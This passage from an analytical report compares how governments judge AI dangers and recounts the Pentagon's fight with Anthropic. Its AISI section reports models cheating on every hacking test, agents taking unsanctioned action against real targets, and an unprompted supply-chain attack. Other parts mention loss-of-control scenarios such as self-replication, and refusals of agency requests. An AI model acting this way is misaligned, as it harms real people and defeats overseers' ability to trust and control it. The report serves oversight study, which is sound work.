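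Trump did accept the danger of losing to China. He said the United States must not lose the race, and that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. This is race framing, which describes AI mainly as a contest that must not be lost to a rival. It makes a slowdown look reckless, whatever a developer says about its own models.

Trump did not cite a test or an intelligence finding in the posts that either outlet quotes. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, offers a political explanation. In this account, Trump sees the AI boom, with its new data centres, factories and power plants, as his own achievement and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him credit. Some of his allies in Silicon Valley had already been saying the alarm was manufactured. David Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former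 Biden officials, and he and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated operation timed for the elections.

That account explains why Trump might dismiss the warnings, but it has no bearing on whether they are correct.

However, Trump does think the developers can do harm. In the same series of posts, he claimed that his administration had stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things. That month he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He seems to believe that the people who run an AI company can misbehave and that a firm president can stop them, but not that people could lose control of the AI itself. His government's measures against Anthropic fit that belief.

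President Trump and the intelligence agencies agree about China. They differ on human control of AI, though by less than the word "hoax" suggests. The agencies call human control essential, so they must take the possibility of losing it seriously. But they never said that losing it would kill everyone, which is the claim Trump ridiculed.

In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the current director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Gabbard had warned about autonomous machines seven months earlier, when she held the same office. Clayton began with a different danger, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

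The group's charter is broader than that remark suggests. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, including threats to biosecurity, the water supply, finance and energy, and the possible harm from too much regulation. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers among those it will consult. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and a Pentagon official to lead the group makes model safety a national security matter, decided in secret. He said the choice also pushes aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

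### Britain: how the AI Security Institute tests models

Britain relies more on experiments. It set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government claims in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI has a larger testing team than any other government-backed AI body.

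The simplest tests are sets of hundreds of questions, on subjects such as chemistry or biology, that a computer marks. They show what a model knows but not what it can do with that knowledge. To test that, the institute gives the model tools and a longer task, such as finding its way through a simulated company network (a "cyber range"). Other teams try to break a model's safeguards, check whether it would sabotage safety research, or test whether a developer's internal monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. When it tests monitoring, the institute examines the company's conduct as well as its product, as Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators should.

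Results depend on how testers set up the task. AISI has found that agents succeed more often when they can use more computing power, so a tester with a small budget can underestimate a model. Testers can also overestimate a model. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, and testers who don't notice the cheating may credit a model with a skill it did not use.

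On 1 December 2026 the institute published its most alarming result so far. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest range, a simulated network named Zero Energy, without human help. Experts had spent five months building and securing the network, and had not planted a way in. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

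GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended another. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Twelve runs may sound like few, but they are enough to rule out luck. If a model's true success rate on this network were *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be

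P(12 out of 12) = *p*^12

That chance falls below 5% when *p* is below about 0.78, so GPT-6.2 Astra almost certainly beats Zero Energy more than three-quarters of the time. The calculation applies only to Zero Energy, not to a real company's network.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI builds into the public versions.
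- Nobody was defending the network or watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers had intended, although they had no login details.
- The network had no real users or cloud systems, and the institute kept it off the internet.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations on protecting their computers. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A small firm with old software and no security staff has no active defenders either, so the test may have been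 no easier than a real attack on such a firm.

In terms of the revised threat formula, the institute measured capability and deliberately left out most of what determines whether capability leads to harm. Safeguards on the public versions reduce the danger for now, but they will matter less once developers release equally capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that the institute thinks this may happen in 2027. The institute's own measurements make this plausible. In July it found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

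### Britain's evidence on loss of control

The institute has also lost control of AI agents itself. During a routine hacking test in 2026, agents took what it calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) without being told to. It had also reported in September that GPT-6 Astra took similar actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

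In the Zero Energy test the models did what the testers asked, so the result mainly supports a fear of misuse. In the 2026 incident, agents did something the testers had not asked for, and their targets were real. The incident was still far from loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' stricter sense. The institute has since tightened its security and says there is more to do. If a government body that specialises in dangerous models could not fully contain one, officials have some reason to doubt a company's assurance that it can.

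British ministers don't regard the developers mainly as a threat. In the announcement accompanying the institute's trends report, the government called AI central to its "mission of national renewal" and presented testing as a way to make people comfortable using AI. The institute works with the companies it worries about, and needs their goodwill to get early access to their next models.

### China: the security minister's article

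Chen Yixin heads China's Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign intelligence and the secret police. On 13 September he published an article on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* calls his article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the danger.

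Chen listed six major risks and began with political disinformation, which the American agencies left out. He wrote that "hostile forces" were using generative AI to invent political rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk, and that this directly threatened China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". The existential threat he described was to a political regime, not to humanity. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a translator's summary of the ministry's position, describes it as a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power and to the socialist system.

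He then turned to hacking and named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He called them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in how fast attackers can find weaknesses and write malicious software, and a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

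Singer's formula describes Chen's reasoning quite well. Public evidence supports him on capability. The British institute had found Mythos a clear advance, and GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic had given only selected partners access to Mythos, so Chen's ministry may have known little more about it than any reader of those results. On intent, he offered only an assumption about hostile foreigners and cited no incident in which they had used these models. An American official could make the same argument about a Chinese model, with the same lack of evidence about intent.

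Chen also warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to gather state data and trade secrets, and that countries with a lead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology or monopolise standards. He took the war between the United States and Iran as proof that the side with better technology now has the advantage in battle. He therefore concluded that China must become self-sufficient in key technologies, including advanced chips, according to *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر* in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News.

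Chen has an interest in this conclusion because his ministry, which protects the Party from foreign enemies, gains authority when officials see AI as a weapon of those enemies. His article also appeared shortly before Xi was due to visit Trump in Washington, so he may have been writing partly for Americans.

He did, however, ask for limits at home. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks soon, because the technology was moving faster than the law. The day after the article came out, Trump wrote that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. That doesn't match what Xi's security minister was asking for, whatever Xi himself had said.

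### China on loss of control

Chen did not discuss human extinction or the American calls to slow down. Other Chinese bodies have written about loss of control, though mostly in guidance and diplomatic statements. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In September 2024 a national committee on cybersecurity standards published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide for developers and regulators. The framework described a future risk that AI systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles.

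These statements show that the idea is respectable in Beijing, which some American commentators doubt. They are weaker evidence that Chinese leaders fear the danger. It is easy to write a risk into a framework, and the state has meanwhile committed itself to spreading AI through science, industry, government and daily life under the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted in 2025. More than 500 million Chinese had used AI applications by the middle of 2026. So China has an internal disagreement too, between the part of the state that is promoting AI and the part that warns it could undermine the Party.

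### The European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a model poses "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable and could do harm across the European market, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's definition of a frontier developer.

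A July 2025 code of practice, written by independent experts for the European Commission, requires developers to assess every such model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. The experts define loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mention deception and self-replication among the possible causes. The code is the clearest of the official documents discussed here in treating loss of control as a risk for companies to manage now.

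Developers supply most of the evidence. A company that signs the code examines its own model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office. The office can demand more information or run its own evaluation of the model, but it begins with the company's account. This is a weakness if the company is careless or dishonest. But officials don't have to guess a developer's motives, because its duties don't depend on them.

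The same is true of nationality. A developer from Hangzhou that sells in Europe faces the same four questions as one from San Francisco. Many European politicians worry about depending on American or Chinese technology, but rivalry between states is not one of the four risks. The EU has no frontier developer as strong as the leading American ones, which may make it easier for the EU to judge all developers by the same standard.

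### The assessments compared

No government in this comparison gives much weight to job losses, although they are among Americans' most common worries. Intelligence agencies and testing institutes look for enemies, accidents and crimes, and these categories don't cover a product that legally replaces workers. Governments also pay little attention to the developers' own power. Chen fears the power of foreign states, and Trump objects to particular executives.

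The strength of the evidence also varies widely. The British result is narrow, but others can examine how the institute reached it. Trump's judgement covers the whole future of humanity and has no basis that anyone can check.

| Who is judging | Dangers stressed | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Rivalry with China; loss of control, briefly | Intelligence on foreign capabilities and aims | U.S. Intelligence Community |
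| President Trump | Rivalry with China; he dismisses loss of control | No test or intelligence finding in the posts quoted | NDTV, Anews |
| US testers (CAISI and GAO) | Misuse; for CAISI, also rivalry | More than 40 evaluations by CAISI; four covert tests by GAO | NIST, MeriTalk |
| Britain | Misuse, especially hacking; loss of control | Controlled tests of models; an incident during the institute's own testing | AISI, Infosecurity Magazine |
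| China's security minister | Misuse by hostile foreigners; rivalry with the United States | Capabilities of two American models; the Iran war; no alleged attack with either model | Martin, Shorouk News |
| European Union | Misuse; loss of control | Expert analysis; developers' assessments of their own models | AI Act and code of practice |

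## Why did the US government label an American AI company a security risk?

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Officials had rarely used the powers behind this label, and an analysis in Lawfare counts one publicly reported earlier case. Anthropic said the government had never publicly applied the label to an American company, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*.

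Officials can label something a threat without believing in the danger, though a label with legal consequences seems better evidence of fear than a speech. A threat label is sincere if officials apply it because they believe in the danger it names, and instrumental if they apply it mainly for another purpose, such as winning a negotiation, punishing a critic or justifying exceptional measures (which scholars call securitization). A sincere label can still be wrong, and officials who fear one danger may choose a label that names another. Outsiders can usually only guess at the motive, but Anthropic sued, and the lawsuit made official memos and private emails public.

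### The two uses Anthropic refused

Much of the public evidence is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon knew this when it gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

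That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract, which suggests that the demand was not specific to Anthropic. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

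Tension grew after an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, questioned Claude's role in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

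Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Some senators called the threats incoherent, since one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The threats make sense together as bargaining, because Anthropic would lose either way. They also fit a fear of depending on a supplier that can refuse, since the government could remove that danger by either compelling the supplier or getting rid of it.

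Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The orders of 27 February and the March designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. He called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Just over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani reports in *Judge* (2026).

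Officials set out their reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, one working day after Hegseth's post. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote it. Pentagon rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said a reorganisation had given the task to his office. In the memo, he wrote that the risk had grown during the contract talks as Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought a say in operations, questioned Claude's use in one operation and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day.

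Hegseth relied on both Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Their definitions of a supply chain risk look similar, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that a difference of a few words led to opposite results in court.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
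| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

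### The Pentagon's case

An AI developer can train a model to refuse particular tasks, a kind of control that a rifle manufacturer doesn't have over its rifles. A military customer may first discover a refusal in the middle of a battle.

Suppose the navy uses a model from Larkfield, the invented developer, to decide which incoming missiles to shoot down first. Larkfield has trained the model not to take part in autonomous killing. One night there are too many missiles for the crew to approve each shot, so they tell the model to fire on its own, and it declines. Daniel, the retired naval officer, would say Larkfield's good intentions don't help that crew. He would add that Congress and the courts set the limits on war and surveillance, and that voters can remove a president but not Larkfield's chief executive.

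Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a similar argument after Lin ruled against the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

The Pentagon had some evidence for this worry. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Testing might not settle the matter. Government lawyers argued that an AI model is too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like a piece of hardware, and Bengio and colleagues'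 warning about safety tests supports their argument.

The evidence is weaker than the argument, however. The health agency was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In the Pentagon's version, the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce those terms. Claude's training might still have made it refuse some requests, but the government did not show that this had happened in a military operation. Every developer's models are also opaque, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect.

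The Pentagon could also have avoided the danger by buying from another company. Its lawyers replied that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supplied. This is a real problem, but Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already provide ways to exclude a subcontractor.

### Why Lin rejected the fear of sabotage

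On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, which seems to show little urgency given that officials had warned of an unacceptable threat. This is only weak evidence of their motives, though, because the FASCSA designation was still in force.

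On 27 August Lin ruled that the Section 3252 designation was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and gone beyond what the law allows. The government won on only a few points, including its defence against a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic's technical staff explained that a model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the company cannot access it. An update is a completely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government did not rebut this, but argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

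Lin also compared officials' alleged fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software with how they behaved. Michael's memo calling Anthropic hostile was dated 2 March. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." On 17 April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Lin concluded that none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

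How much Michael's email proves depends on which fear is in question. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

odds of bargaining after the email = odds before × P(email | bargaining) ÷ P(email | fear)

Suppose officials who were only bargaining would send such an email 60% of the time, and officials who feared sabotage would send it 5% of the time. The email then multiplies the odds that they were bargaining rather than fearing sabotage by 12. But officials who feared *refusals* would also welcome a contract that ruled them out, so they might send it 50% of the time. In that case, the email multiplies the odds of bargaining over fear of refusals by only 1.2. These percentages are made up, but they illustrate why Lin's argument is strong against the idea that officials feared sabotage and weak against the idea that they feared refusals.

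The government weakened its own case by telling Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If officials believed that in March, a signed contract would not have protected them, and Michael had little reason to want one.

The Mythos talks are weaker evidence. Governments sometimes buy from suppliers they distrust when nobody else sells anything as good, and Epoch AI found that Mythos was much better than other models at exploiting software flaws. An agency can also use a model to look for such flaws without trusting it in a weapon.

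The strongest evidence of retaliation is what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth complained about Anthropic's rhetoric in the post that ordered the designation, and Michael listed the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons it was a risk. Lin pointed out that Section 3252 targets covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its objections openly.

### How the label survived

On 3 September, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). He was right about the law, though the statement sounded like defiance. Lin had struck down only the Section 3252 designation, and the FASCSA designation still applied while Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit.

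On 8 April, while the United States was at war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend that designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform security tasks, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Katsas counted training Claude to refuse some requests as manipulation. Because Anthropic does this deliberately,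 he considered manipulation a "certainty", RedState reports. He saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that a designation under FASCSA does not require bad intentions.

Section 3252, as Lin read it, requires an official to have some reason to suspect hostile intent, which is close to Singer's formula of capability multiplied by intent. But under FASCSA, as Katsas read it, a supplier's ability to limit its product can be enough to justify the label. So the surviving label doesn't mean that the government considers Anthropic an enemy, although the words "national security risk" may suggest that to the public.

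Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that FASCSA also requires malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis of the ruling, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns about Katsas's reading in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asking whether a logistics company would become a security risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider by threatening to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If so many suppliers could qualify, the definition can't explain why Hegseth chose this company.

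The two courts also disagreed about motive, and no difference in wording can explain that. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit found that the criticism did not cause the FASCSA designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. It gave little weight to the Pentagon's continued work with Anthropic, which it considered limited. Because the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and deferred to him on national security, its ruling is weak evidence that the danger was real or that fear was his only motive.

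Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

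For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts under FASCSA, but a permanent injunction blocks the Section 3252 designation. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. Officials had called the danger too urgent for advance notice, but by 19 October the Pentagon had still not published the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe.

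### The export control directive of June 2026

The government acted against Anthropic again on 12 June, this time with a directive under export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had launched two versions of a new model that week. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that passed sensitive questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected security experts and infrastructure providers. The Indian Express reports that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

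Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The company probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no detailed explanation. Anthropic believed officials were reacting to a report that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the software flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.

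If Anthropic was right, the directive did little to protect anyone, since an attacker could use another model. But Anthropic had a product to defend, and the demonstration may not have revealed everything Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Fable 5 was based on the same class of model as Mythos Preview, which had been further ahead of the trend in hacking than GPT-5.5. Officials may also have had evidence they did not share.

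The directive fit a fear of foreign access better than a fear of misuse in general. It barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using Fable 5 but would have let an American criminal continue. Officials may have chosen export controls because they could use them quickly, not because they wanted to divide users exactly by nationality.

The shutdown was temporary, and by December Anthropic was offering a newer model, Fable 5.2, to the public.

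### Fear, bargaining and punishment

The best-supported explanation is that the Pentagon feared Claude would disobey. Anthropic openly refused two uses that the Pentagon wanted to keep available, and Michael argued with Amodei about them in private for weeks before anyone mentioned a supply chain risk. An official who sincerely feared a refusal in combat would want to keep Claude out of military systems, including those that contractors build, which is roughly what the FASCSA designation does. The designation may still be excessive, given how little evidence there was of Claude refusing military work, but it can be explained without a hidden motive.

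Michael's case for the designation did not include misuse by criminals or access by foreigners, and it was Anthropic that feared misuse, by the Pentagon. Criminal misuse and foreign access are both plausible reasons for the June directive, but the government has not disclosed its evidence, so its fear is hard to assess. The timing gives some reason to suspect retaliation, because Anthropic was suing the government and preparing to sell shares. However, there is much less evidence of it than in February, when Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics in the orders themselves.

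Hegseth's ultimatum and Michael's willingness to sign a contract with a company he had just called hostile both look like bargaining, but the broader orders of 27 February look like punishment. Trump's ban led the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, to stop using Claude, although the agency's use seems unlikely to have endangered soldiers. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic threatened the company with enormous losses and did little to make any military system safer. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for it.

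The same officials took all these steps within a week, so fear and anger probably both influenced them. The designation is therefore poor evidence that Washington considers Anthropic's models more dangerous than OpenAI's. By the end of the government's argument before Lin, the Pentagon's distrust was the only thing that set Anthropic apart.

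## Why can a small or distant actor look like an existential threat?

American officials have treated Anthropic and DeepSeek as risks to national security, although neither company has soldiers or territory. Governments have often feared weak or distant actors more than strong or nearby ones, and some of the reasons also apply to AI developers.

### Power, distance and intentions

The political scientist Stephen Walt studied which states governments fear by looking at their alliances. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt (1988) argues that governments ally against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. In his theory, the threat a state poses depends on its power (its total resources), geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. Distance matters because armies and navies lose strength far from home.

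Power alone doesn't predict alliances well. The United States joined the stronger side in the First World War. Before it entered, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, and Germany and Austria had 19.2%. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, but many countries sided with the United States. Walt argues that this was because Germany and the Soviet Union looked more aggressive than their stronger opponents.

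He gives no weights for the four factors and accepts that the balance of threats would be difficult to measure. This makes the theory flexible, perhaps too flexible, because a high enough estimate of bad intentions can make almost any state look like the greatest threat. To predict who will frighten whom, we also need to know where beliefs about intentions come from.

Nuclear weapons show how much beliefs about who might use a weapon can matter. Before China tested its first bomb in 1964, a director of the CIA predicted that a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war almost inevitable, but no such war followed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* recounts that fear of the superpowers' bombs almost vanished after the Cold War, while terrorists and "rogue nations" that might acquire a bomb became a new source of alarm. The superpowers still had the largest arsenals,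 but people had changed their minds about who might use a bomb.

### Friends and enemies

Constructivist theorists of international relations hold that weapons and money affect politics only through what people believe about their owners. In *Constructing International Politics*, Wendt (1995) argues, for example, that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not.

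Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent. Britain has 500 weapons and North Korea has 5, so North Korea seems more threatening only if Americans think it is more than 100 times as likely to use them. They can easily think so if they put Britain's likelihood close to zero. But friendship doesn't prevent accidents, and an accident has more chances to happen in an arsenal of 500 weapons than in an arsenal of 5, whoever owns them. Someone who judges AI developers by nationality could likewise overlook the risk of an accident at a developer in a friendly country.

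Experiments support Wendt's view of identity but also suggest that power matters. *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) reports three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States. Participants perceived more threat when their own side was militarily weak and less when they shared an identity with the other side. In two of the three experiments, the effect of power depended on identity. Shared identity also made participants more willing to cooperate on economic policy.

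Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero later ran a study with Müller in Spain and Germany, using Russia as the other country. Savickas (2013), in *Influences of Power Asymmetry and Value Similarity on the Perception of Threat*, reports that similar values could cancel out the fear that came from being weaker. For economic rather than military threats, the balance of power made no difference, but people still felt more threatened by a country with different values. Savickas repeated the study in Hungary for a master's thesis. Similar values again reduced perceived threat, but Hungarians' views of Russians were harder to change than those of Germans and Spaniards, perhaps because Hungary had spent decades under Soviet domination.

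All these participants judged countries, not companies. If people judge companies the same way, an American who distrusts a Chinese developer would probably be slow to change that opinion after a new test result.

### Does strength make people feel safer?

American leaders worried about guerrillas in Vietnam even at the height of their power. In *The Psychology of Power*, Pomeroy (2021) looked for an explanation in psychologists' research on powerful people, who tend to rely more on gut feelings and stereotypes. That research left unclear whether power makes people more or less fearful, because it also linked a lack of power to anxiety and attention to threats. His later studies found that feeling powerful makes people see more threat.

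In the first experiment, in July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually attacking with it. Some participants, chosen at random, led a country much more powerful than the neighbour, with a 90% chance of stopping the nuclear programme by force. The others led a country of similar power, with a 10% chance of stopping it. Participants leading the powerful country had less to fear, but they rated the neighbour about 0.25 points more threatening on a scale from 0 to 10.

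A second experiment, with 1,434 American adults in May 2024, added a weak country with only a 5% chance of stopping the programme. The powerful country's leaders agreed more strongly than the weak country's leaders that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. Their support for attacking it was also 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale. They considered the matter more urgent and felt more confident in their judgement.

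In both experiments, the powerful countries also had a much better chance of a successful strike, so the results can't separate the effect of feeling powerful from the temptation to strike when it is more likely to work. People who favour a strike may describe the target as more hostile to justify it. The effects on perceived threat, at a quarter of a point, are also too small to make a minor nuisance look like an existential threat.

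Two other studies looked at real officials and elites. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. A computer analysis of 142 million words of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War measured which words tended to occur in similar contexts. Words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong hostility were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness. Neither study shows whether the sense of strength came before the sense of threat. An official writing about a Soviet threat may have mentioned American strength to reassure the reader.

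The experiments also conflict with those of Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, who found that weakness increases perceived threat. Strength may lower people's estimate of what an enemy could do but raise their suspicion of what it wants to do, which could reconcile some of the results. Holbrook (2017) found this combination when Americans and Spaniards judged Syrian refugees. Compared with liberals, conservatives in both countries thought refugees were more likely to be terrorists but imagined them as less physically formidable. Conservatives' greater confidence that the army or police could stop terrorism partly explained this pattern. This does not explain the Beijing result, where people rated the overall threat higher, so it is still unclear whether strength calms or alarms people.

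### What is different about AI

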